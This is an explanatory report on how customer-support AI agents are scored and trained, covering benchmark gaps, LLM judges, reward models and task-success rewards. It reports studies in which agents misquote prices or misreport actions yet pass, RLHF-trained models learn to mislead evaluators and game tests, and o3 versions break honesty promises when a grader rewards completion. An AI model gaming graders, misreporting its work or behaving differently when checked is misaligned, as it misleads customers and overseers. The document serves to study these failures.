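The τ-bench paper warned that a reward of 1 might not be sufficient for success, since an agent could process a return without asking the customer to confirm it. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. In these tasks the customer asks for something that company policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct final database is the original one. By comparison, the agent built on GPT-4o had scored about 35% on the airline tasks.

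An agent could also raise its score by printing the entire database, which would satisfy the string check in 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks. Zhu and colleagues recommend string checks that account for negation, so that "not $69.50" fails, and that an agent cannot pass by listing every possible answer.

τ²-bench, a later version of the benchmark, has a composite score that also covers individual tool calls and plain-language statements about the conversation. But according to *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026), the pass-or-fail reward still compares the final database and the agent's communication with the expected results. The extra checks affect that reward only if the task calls for them.

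*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes a conversation that was scored as successful even though the agent misquoted a price. A customer wanted to upgrade three passengers to business class for less than $1,000 extra. The agent quoted $474 because it mistook the fare for one passenger for the total. Based on the fares in the log, the actual extra cost was about $1,920. The customer accepted, but the conversation ended before the agent changed anything. Since the upgrade was over budget, the goal was an unchanged database, and the agent received full marks, although an agent that ignored the customer would have left the database in the same state.

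### Successes that broke a rule

Cao and colleagues looked for such cases systematically. They added four integrity checks to the benchmark's own measure of success:

- **Company policy, actions:** everything the agent did was within the rules.
- **Company policy, statements:** everything it said about the rules was accurate.
- **Reports of action:** its claims about what it had done matched its tool calls.
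- **Data:** the prices, dates and other details it gave matched what the tools had returned.

Two further checks tested whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and answered every direct question. A conversation counted as a gated success only if it passed all six checks and achieved the goal. Three agents, built on GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, attempted each task four times.

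| Agent and domain | Success | Gated success | Success in all four trials | Gated success in all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 58% | 24% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi, retail | 61% | 27% | 31% | 4% |
| Kimi, airline | 48% | 30% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral, retail | 68% | 16% | 46% | 3% |
| Mistral, airline | 40% | 9% | 18% | 2% |

Between 27% and 78% of the original successes failed at least one check. Applying the checks could also change the choice of agent. Mistral completed more retail tasks than Kimi, but Kimi had more gated successes.

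These percentages cover many kinds of fault, from a wrong price to a needless transfer to a human agent. To find the share due to false statements, we can look at the airline conversations that were scored as successes but failed a check. Cao and colleagues read all 131 and sorted the errors, sometimes finding several in one conversation.

| Agent | Conversations | Errors of all kinds | Statements about company policy | Data |
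|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32 | 37 | 11 | 2 |
| Kimi | 36 | 46 | 22 | 8 |
| Mistral | 63 | 95 | 25 | 27 |

Statements about company policy or data account for 95 of the 178 errors, or 53%. The share was 35% for GPT-5, 65% for Kimi and 55% for Mistral. These figures exclude the check on reports of action because many of its failures were promised actions that never happened. Some failed only because the simulation ended before the assistant could act.

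Not all 95 would have cost anyone money, since some were claims about eligibility that cited no rule but could still be true. Others plainly matter, and the database was correct in each of the following cases. Mistral gave a total of $282 when the tool results implied $542, and told a customer with gold status to expect one free bag when company policy allowed at least three. Kimi moved a customer to the right flights but said the connection left at 5 pm when it left at 11 pm.

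In another conversation, Mistral told a customer that an upgrade would cost $69, but after the customer agreed, the system charged $209. The task required the upgrade, so the database matched. The task listed no required strings, so that check passed automatically. Cao and colleagues also accuse the agent of inventing the original fare of $131, because the log records a payment of $161. That accusation may be unfair, since the $209 charge is exactly the new fare of $340 minus $131, and the other $30 could have been for something else, such as insurance.

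GPT-5, a language model, judged all six checks using the company's rules, the correct outcome and the full log. The researchers confirmed 124 of its 131 airline verdicts, or 95%. They read only conversations that GPT-5 had flagged, so they could not tell how many violations it missed. GPT-5 also judged its own conversations and may have scored them too favorably, although that would not explain the wide difference between Kimi and Mistral.

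Requiring all six checks to pass also gives a needless transfer the same weight as a wrong price. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest weighting violations by risk. A company mainly concerned about consequential factual errors could more simply require only the three checks of the agent's statements to pass and report the other three separately.

### Comparing the evaluators

A company without a goal database often uses an LLM judge as a substitute. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) tested this substitute on 2,160 conversations from τ²-bench. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, almost always gave the same verdict when it scored a conversation twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of conversations. In nearly all the disagreements the judge was more lenient, and it passed 92.3% of the conversations that the benchmark failed.

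Two people then labelled 120 of the conversations. They found 11 in which the agent changed a record when it should have left the database alone, for example by cancelling a booking against company policy, and 55 that were correct in every respect. Im compared several judges with a rule that needs no model. The rule checks whether the task called for a database change and whether one took place.

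| Evaluator | Agreement with people on the task | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Correct conversations failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with company policy | 58% | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 77% | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's own scoring | 82% | 0 | 9 |

The agreement figures are estimates for all 2,160 conversations. When given the company's rules, the strongest judge caught every forbidden change but also marked most of the correct conversations as failures, so the rules did not make it better at telling correct conversations from incorrect ones.

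The simple rule looks impressive for something so crude, but it doesn't check what the agent says. The toilet paper query doesn't require a change to any record, and none of the replies makes one, so the rule would pass both the right answer and the wrong one. When a change is required, the rule doesn't check that it was the right change. The human labels covered the task, company policy and the decision to change a record, but there was no separate label for whether the agent told the truth. The study is therefore much better evidence about wrong actions than about wrong prices. It also rests on 11 forbidden changes, and Im was one of the two annotators.

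The benchmark's scoring was a poor measure of compliance with company policy. It matched the human labels 65% of the time, while labeling every conversation compliant would have matched them 69% of the time. A study by Rabinovich and colleagues, which Im cites, found hidden violations in 8% to 17% of the changes agents made in the airline tasks, even when the final database was correct.

Sharma and colleagues report a much higher figure using their tool, AgentPex, which extracts rules from an agent's instructions and uses a language model to check each conversation against them. Of 58 conversations in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had earned the full τ²-bench reward, 48, or 83%, contained at least one violation. Most violations were of a kind that a customer would hardly notice. Across all 140 Claude conversations, 449 of 723 violations consisted of writing to the customer and calling a tool in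 the same message. In 11 cases the agent did a sum itself instead of using the required calculator, which could produce a wrong total, although the sum the paper quotes is correct.

AgentPex's overall score is a weighted average that cannot exceed the lowest score on any critical check. This cap is a partial gate, but critical checks include rules on style. One agent correctly cancelled two duplicate bookings but lost 15 points for subjective or overly polite phrases, such as saying that the itinerary now made more sense. That deduction alone would have capped its overall score at 85. A company that wants the cap to protect customers has to reserve it for errors that could harm them.

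Other benchmarks score the process directly. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) presents JourneyBench, which measures how well customer-support agents follow a company's procedures. In 703 conversations, agents with explicit control over the steps followed company policy much better, which let GPT-4o mini outperform the larger GPT-4o. However, an agent that follows every step can still misread the price at the last one.

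### When the company's own source is wrong

The data check in Cao and colleagues' study compares the agent's statements with what its tools have returned so far, so the toilet paper agent would pass if it repeated the incorrect 24 from the company's email. An agent that had seen only that email but answered 48 would fail, even though 48 is correct. A benchmark would produce the same errors if its author had copied the required strings from the email.

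Comparing a reply with both the retrieved source and the billing record separates the possible causes:

| | Agrees with the billing record | Contradicts the billing record |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with what the agent retrieved | Correct reply | The company's source is wrong |
| Contradicts what the agent retrieved | Right by luck, or from another source | The agent made the error |

Developers can use the distinction to decide whether to correct the email or the agent. But the customer gets a false number in both cases on the right, so a measure of task success should count both as failures.

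To do that, the company has to decide which record is authoritative for each kind of fact. For prices and quantities, it is usually the billing system, because that determines what the customer pays and receives. For entitlements, it is the current written rules. When the assistant reports an action, it is the system where the action takes effect, such as the ticketing system that had no entry for the case number Facebook's agent made up. The record must also include scheduled changes, because a billing record with only the current order would show 48 rolls at $66.00 and could not be used to confirm the new price.

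A program can then break the reply into facts and values, as PARADISE does, and look each one up. For the wrong reply, it would find a new quantity of 24 where the record has 48. The paraphrase is harder because "the same 48 rolls" only implies the new quantity. Extracting it probably takes a language model, which can make mistakes. But extracting a value is a much narrower task than judging a whole conversation, and a tester can measure how often the model gets it right.

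An incomplete record causes the opposite error. Im also tried having a language model approve each change to the database before the agent made it. To save space, the software cut every message to this model after 800 characters. In one retail conversation, the text showing that the order was still pending came at character 950, so the model never received it. The model rejected a legitimate change to the order five times as a result, and the customer never got the change.

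Even an authoritative record can be wrong. If the billing system had also listed 24, the company would presumably have sent 24 rolls, and the reply would have been true even if the company had intended a different number. When two of a company's sources conflict, an assistant usually can't know which one the company intended. The safest response is to tell the customer about the discrepancy and refer the question to a person. A test should count that as a pass, even though the customer has to wait for the answer.

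## Reward models trained on these scores

Developers use human ratings and preferences to train assistants as well as to test them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first use people's judgments to train a reward model, a neural network that scores replies. They then train the assistant to produce replies that get higher scores. An error such as a wrong price can go unnoticed in testing, and if the reward model misses it, training can make the error more common.

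### Turning preferences into rewards

Most reward models learn from preferences between two replies to the same message. The usual method, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) set out in *RewardBench 2*, is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for comparing things in pairs. If two replies have rewards r₁ and r₂, the chance that a rater prefers the first is:

P(first preferred) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

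Only the gap between the rewards matters. A gap of 0 means an even split, and a gap of 3 means that about 95% of raters choose the reply with the higher reward. To fit the network, developers minimise the average of this loss over all the pairs:

loss = ln(1 + e^(r of rejected reply − r of chosen reply))

If a share p of raters choose the first reply, the loss is lowest when the gap is:

r₁ − r₂ = ln(p / (1 − p))

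The reward gap therefore depends on how often raters prefer one reply to the other, not on how badly the other reply would have affected the customer. If 95% of raters prefer a reply that correctly says 48 rolls to one that says 24, the gap is 2.94. It is also 2.94 if 95% prefer a polite reply to a curt one. If the reward model adds the rewards for accuracy and politeness, a polite reply with the wrong quantity gets the same reward as a curt reply with the right one.

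### Training the assistant

Developers want the assistant to earn high rewards without changing so much that it starts writing nonsense. They usually maximise:

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π stands for the trained model's probabilities and π₀ for the original model's. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two are, and the coefficient β sets the price of moving away from the original. The model that does best under this formula gives each reply y the probability:

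π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training to this optimum multiplies the odds of one reply over another by e^(gap/β), so even a narrow gap has a large effect when β is small.

### When raters miss the wrong number

Suppose raters compare the correct toilet paper reply with a more confident one that promises 24 rolls. Each rater spots the wrong number with probability d. Of those who spot it, 95% prefer the correct reply. Of those who don't, 70% prefer the wrong one because it sounds surer. The correct reply then wins with probability:

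p = 0.95d + 0.30(1 − d)

This is below one half when d is below about 31%. The table assumes that β is 0.1 and that the original model gives the wrong reply 1% of the time and the correct one otherwise.

| Raters who spot the error | Raters who prefer the correct reply | Reward gap in its favour | Odds of the wrong reply | Wrong replies after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | −0.85 | × 4,800 | 98% |
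| 20% | 43% | −0.28 | × 17 | 14% |
| 40% | 56% | 0.24 | ÷ 11 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 69% | 0.80 | ÷ 3,000 | 0.0003% |

When 20% of raters spot the error, the vote is fairly close, at 43 to 57, but a mistake that was rare before training still reaches one in seven customers afterward. Malik and colleagues used a β of 0.05 in their training runs, which would square the factor of 17, raising it to about 280.

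The percentages are invented, and real training usually stops well short of the optimum. A neural reward model also generalises across many messages, so it may give this pair a different gap. The 70% is plausible, though, because Hosking and colleagues found that crowd workers overlook more errors in confident text.

A company can also use a reward model without further training, by generating several replies and sending the one with the highest reward (best-of-N sampling). If a wrong reply gets a higher reward than the correct ones, the company sends it whenever it appears among the candidates. With 16 candidates and an error rate of 1%, a wrong reply is sent about 15% of the time. COMET had a similar effect when Amrhein and Sennrich used it to choose translations.

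Better raters won't help if the reward model lacks the information they used. Suppose raters have the billing records and always choose the right quantity, which is 48 rolls for half the customers and 24 for the rest. If the reward model is given only the conversation, each number wins half the time in its training data, so it learns to favour neither. It can still learn any preference the raters have about wording.

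### Errors that reward models miss

Malik and colleagues tested whether reward models detect factual errors. Each of the 475 questions in their factuality set has one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, so guessing scores 25%. The 21 leading models, some of them LLM judges, scored between 67% and 87%.

Some of the wrong answers were ordinary mistakes by language models, and others came from models instructed to insert subtle errors. Reward models did worst when all the wrong answers were ordinary mistakes, so a test made only of inserted errors would overstate their accuracy. An assistant's wrong prices are usually ordinary mistakes too. The final set mixes the two kinds, with ordinary mistakes in about 44% of the questions. Two language models decided which answers were accurate, so a wrong answer would count as correct if both missed the error.

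One small part of *RewardBench 2* also measures something close to penalty size. It contains 102 questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". To do well, a reward model has to score every right answer above every wrong one, by more than the spread among the right answers. For the toilet paper replies, the false 24 would have to lower the score more than any harmless change of wording does.

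A reward model can also favour a bad answer because it looks better. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests this with good and bad answers that differ in small details of content. According to *AdaJudge* (2026), each of its roughly 1,330 prompts has three good answers and three bad ones, one in each of three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Every good answer is compared with every bad one, giving nine pairs per prompt, and the hard pairs are those in which the bad answer has the more elaborate style. *RM-Bench* tested nearly 40 reward models, and even the best struggled to beat chance on the hard pairs.

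Newer reward models do better. In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one to list the differences between two replies and label each as material or immaterial before choosing. Factual correctness counts as material, while length and formatting usually don't. The model scored 76.1% on RM-Bench, compared with 72.5% for GPT-4o, although these overall scores average the hard pairs with easier ones. A model trained this way should identify the quantity as the material difference between the toilet paper replies, but it would still need the billing record to determine which quantity is right.

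### Biases that favour the wrong reply

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured five biases that could give a false reply extra reward, toward length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while leaving the rest alone, and collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. Across four reward models and three LLM judges, the models' preferences differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. The reward models disagreed with the majority more than 50% of the time on jargon and on vagueness.

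The reward models' training data was only slightly skewed. When one of two replies contained jargon, for example, people had chosen that reply 54.4% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with human preferences but +0.36 with a reward model's. The overall disagreement fell to 32.5% after training on extra examples in which the exaggerated version loses.

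Flattery matters most for the toilet paper case, because the agent may have confirmed the false figure of 24 simply to agree with the customer. The LLM judges preferred the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't vary whether the answers were true, so their results don't show how often this preference would outweigh a factual error.

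*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on RewardBench 2, on right and wrong answers to questions about general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. All five gave a higher reward to a wrong answer stated directly than to the same answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer was hedged instead, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Training against such a reward model could teach an assistant to state prices it hasn't checked.

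Some newer reward models also penalised correct answers for being wordy, after their developers had tried to remove the usual preference for long answers. Fein and colleagues reduced the length and confidence biases by finding the direction in the network's internal activity that encoded each one and removing it. The method didn't work well on flattery.

Stock phrases can make a reward model prefer a wrong date to the right one. In an example from *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), a reward model correctly ranked 2 August 1776 above 4 July as the date the Declaration of Independence was signed. The ranking flipped after the researchers added a warning to the correct answer and a sentence calling the wrong one helpful and safe. This was a deliberate attack, and the example was chosen because it worked. But training reinforces whatever raises the reward, so an assistant could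 easily learn to add a reassuring sentence.

### Accuracy can hide a weaker signal

Developers usually check a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred reply gets the higher reward. Accuracy ignores the size of the gap between the two rewards. If 90% of raters prefer the correct reply, the gap is 2.20. If a fault reverses 20% of the labels, the correct reply wins only 74% of the time and the gap falls to 1.05. The correct reply still ranks first, so accuracy doesn't change, but a pleasant tone can more easily outweigh the error.

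Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found this pattern after training reward models of two sizes on a public set of preferences with between 0% and 50% of the labels swapped at random. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, but the average gap had halved with 16% of the labels swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger.

The effect also depended on which pairs had their labels swapped. With 30% of the labels swapped, the smaller model reversed 23% of its preferences when the swaps affected the clearest pairs and 40% when they affected the closest ones. To a rater without the record, a pair that differs by one number may well look close.

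Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, and scored the chosen replies with a reward model trained on the original labels. The model trained with half its labels swapped did no better than picking at random. But the scores it gave its picks rose steadily as it had more replies to choose from, so a developer watching those scores would have seen apparent progress. The original labels are an imperfect standard, though, because participants in Wu's study agreed with them only 56% of the time.

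A reward model's high accuracy on a benchmark doesn't guarantee good training either. Malik and colleagues trained the same model with 17 different reward models and averaged its results on nine general tasks. One reward model that scored 49.8 on RewardBench 2 raised the average from 54.1 to 60.2. Another scored 72.9 but raised it only to 54.5, probably because it was built on a different base model from the one being trained. Neither the benchmark nor the nine tasks measure whether a company's assistant will misquote prices.

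### Trained models that mislead people

In 2024, Wen, Zhong and colleagues showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that ordinary RLHF can teach a model to make its errors more convincing. They trained a small model to answer questions about long passages and justify its answers. One reward model was trained on people's judgments of such answers, and another on general preferences from the website Chatbot Arena. They trained a second model to write programs and, to imitate a hurried human tester, rewarded any program that passed two simple tests.

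Thirty-five people then judged the answers, with the passage and three minutes for each. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. When the reward model was trained on judgments of such answers, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% before training to 65.1% after it. The share of wrong programs accepted rose by 18.3 points. The trained models had learned to invent or select supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests.

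Both models were tiny by current standards, and neither task involved customers. A support rater comparing one number with a billing record also has an easier job than someone searching a passage of about 5,000 tokens in three minutes. The experiment is relevant to assistants mainly because the evaluators had access to the evidence and were still misled more often after the models were trained.

The closest shopping test is a simulated one by Liang and colleagues. Buyers had more regrets when the chatbot had learned from immediate ratings, but the study did not count false statements.

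More recent work suggests that a model can learn to pursue the grader's approval itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other said the reverse.

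Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. The figures for an earlier version were 40% and 24%. The late version had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so the main change was the drop when the grader appeared to value honesty.

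In tests of coding style, too, the later versions tended to follow the grader's supposed preferences more closely, although the trend varied between tests. These versions were never products, and the experiment didn't test customer service. If an assistant acquired the same tendency, it might report refunds accurately when there were signs that its report would be checked against the records, and less accurately when there were signs that it would be scored for tone. Testers would then have to make the two situations indistinguishable to the assistant.

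### Rewards for task success

One alternative is to drop the reward model and reward the assistant for completing the customer's task. In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with τ-bench's simulated shop and airline. The assistant earned a reward of 1 if it completed the task and 0 if it didn't.

They used a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The agent attempts each task several times, eight in this case, and each attempt gets an advantage:

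advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes the messages and tool calls in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Zhao and colleagues removed τ-bench's check on the content of the agent's messages during training because they found that it made correct tool use harder to learn. The reward therefore did not depend on whether the agent told the customer the truth.

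The toilet paper query, for instance, changes no record. All eight attempts would earn 1 whatever quantity they gave, so every advantage would be 0 and the agent would learn nothing from the task. The result is worse when a customer asks for both an order change and a price. If four of the eight attempts change the order correctly but two of those four misquote the price, all four get an advantage of +1, so training reinforces the two wrong prices along with the correct changes.

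This kind of reward penalizes some false statements. If the task requires an escalation, an agent that makes up a case number fails because the database contains no ticket. But the reward doesn't penalize wrong prices, invented rules or promises as long as the final records are right.

The largest agent's task success rose from 47.6% to 72.6% on the shop tasks and from 18.5% to 46.5% on the airline tasks. But the training data contained 115 shop and 50 airline tasks, the same numbers as in the whole benchmark, so the agent had probably practised on the tasks it was tested on. On the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, a domain outside that training data, its success rose from 24.8% to 28.3%.

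The agents also used τ-bench's calculator less as training went on. Zhao and colleagues consider this more efficient, since the calculator contributed little to completing the tasks. That may be right, but the reward gave the agents no reason to use the calculator for a total that only the customer would see. The study didn't measure whether wrong totals became more common.

Other training environments have similar gaps. *UserRL* (2025), by Qian, Liu and colleagues, combines τ-bench tasks with seven other environments, most of which also involve simulated users. In one of them, the agent argues against the user's opinion and is scored on how far the user's attitude changes, so a false argument would earn the same reward as an equally persuasive true one.

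### A support agent trained on supported claims

Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence about customer service in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*. They trained a deployed agent to answer questions about a referral programme, in which customers earn bonuses for inviting friends. They had thousands of human operators' replies to learn from, but when they checked 8,680 factual claims in these replies, they could fully verify only 74.8% with the documents and customer records available to the agent. Many of the other claims may have been true, but an agent that imitated them would learn to make claims it couldn't verify.

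The team therefore rewarded individual claims. Leaving out a small bonus for searching the documents, the core of the reward is:

reward = p × (0.3 + 0.7c) × penalties

Precision p measures how well the evidence the agent retrieved supports the claims in its reply. Coverage c measures how many of the operator's verified claims the reply includes, adjusted for whether the reply meets the customer's need. The penalties cover broken response rules, ignored requests and overlong output.

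Stoianov and colleagues compared several versions of the reward on real conversations excluded from training. They used GPT-5.5 as a judge to flag answers that contained unsupported claims, contradicted the evidence or broke a rule.

| What the reward measured | Answers flagged | Customer's need addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 24.8% | 61.8% |
| Coverage of verified operator claims only | 76.7% | 86.8% |
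| Both, counting all operator claims | 39.1% | 72.6% |
| Both, counting verified claims only | 32.5% | 68.3% |
| Final version, with penalties | 8.6% | 71.5% |

Coverage alone works like a similarity score, because it rewards an agent for repeating what is in a reference and ignores any false claims the agent adds. Training on it produced by far the most flagged answers, even though the references contained only verified claims. The resulting agent also scored best on addressing the customer's need, so a developer who looked only at that measure would have chosen it.

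Another version of the agent was trained with extra reward for matching templates of good operator replies, with placeholders for the customer's details. A judge of template conformity preferred this version's replies to the final version's in 74.2% of the comparisons it decided. But 23.5% of this version's answers contained flagged errors, compared with 8.6% for the final version. With real customers, it closed 78.6% of conversations without human help, compared with 84.4% for the final version. Human assessors found critical errors in 2.8% of its conversations and 0.9% of the final version's.

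In a later trial with about 17,500 conversations in each group, the final agent closed 80.8% without a human, compared with 63.3% for the company's older bot. Fewer customers wrote again within 48 hours (28.9% versus 34.1%), so the agent wasn't simply closing conversations too early. Assessors found critical errors in 0.7% of 722 reviewed segments. This is good evidence that a claim-based reward can work in customer service, although the trial tested the documents, tools and training together and lasted only eight days.

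The reward still does not penalize some false statements. It compares a claim with what the agent retrieved, so an agent that had retrieved the email with the typo would get full credit for repeating the false 24. The study also provides no evidence about false reports of refunds or cancellations, because the agent could only look things up.

Longer replies also reduce the penalty for an error. If precision is the share of claims that are supported, one wrong price among four claims lowers it to 0.75, but one among 20 lowers it only to 0.95. An agent could therefore offset a wrong price by adding true but unnecessary statements.

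### Severity weights and gates in training

Developers can counter this dilution by penalizing serious errors more heavily or by using a gate, which withholds the reward when an answer contains one. Stoianov and colleagues tried a partial gate, which multiplied the reward by 0.4 + 0.6g, where g is a judge's score for following the response rules. This reduced the share of flagged answers from 26.7% to 17.2%, but an answer that broke every rule would still keep 40% of its reward.

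They later replaced the gate with ten yes-or-no checks, based on errors that human assessors had found in 674 answers. Each check had a weight between 0.1 and 0.5. With the rest of the reward unchanged, flagged answers fell from 12.3% to 8.1%, and the share that addressed the customer's need rose by ten percentage points. A check was included only if it flagged more than 5% of the agent's conversations. A mistake that costs a customer hundreds of dollars but occurs once in 200 conversations would not have had its own check, though the precision score might still penalise it.

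Severity weights have another problem under GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards cancels much of their effect. Suppose seven of eight attempts are flawless and one contains an error with a penalty of w. The faulty attempt's advantage is −√7, or about −2.65, whether w is 1 or 100, so a price that is wrong by one cent gets the same correction as one that is ten times too high.

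Weights do matter when a group contains different kinds of errors. Suppose six attempts are flawless, one has a clumsy phrase with a penalty of 1, and one has a wrong price with a penalty of 5. If the price penalty rises to 139, the weight based on expected loss in the earlier example, the wrong-price attempt's advantage only moves from −2.59 to −2.65. The clumsy attempt's advantage rises from −0.15 to +0.36, almost the same as that of a flawless attempt. The main effect of the heavier weight is therefore to stop the agent from learning to avoid clumsy phrases. A developer who wants costly errors to have a larger effect can skip dividing by the standard deviation.

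A large enough penalty can make up for a checker that misses errors at random. In the worked case, raters gave the wrong reply an advantage of 0.28. If a check against the billing record catches half of the wrong quantities, a penalty of 2 lowers the wrong reply's reward by 1 point on average. With a β of 0.1, training would then divide the odds of the wrong reply by about 1,300 instead of multiplying them by 17.
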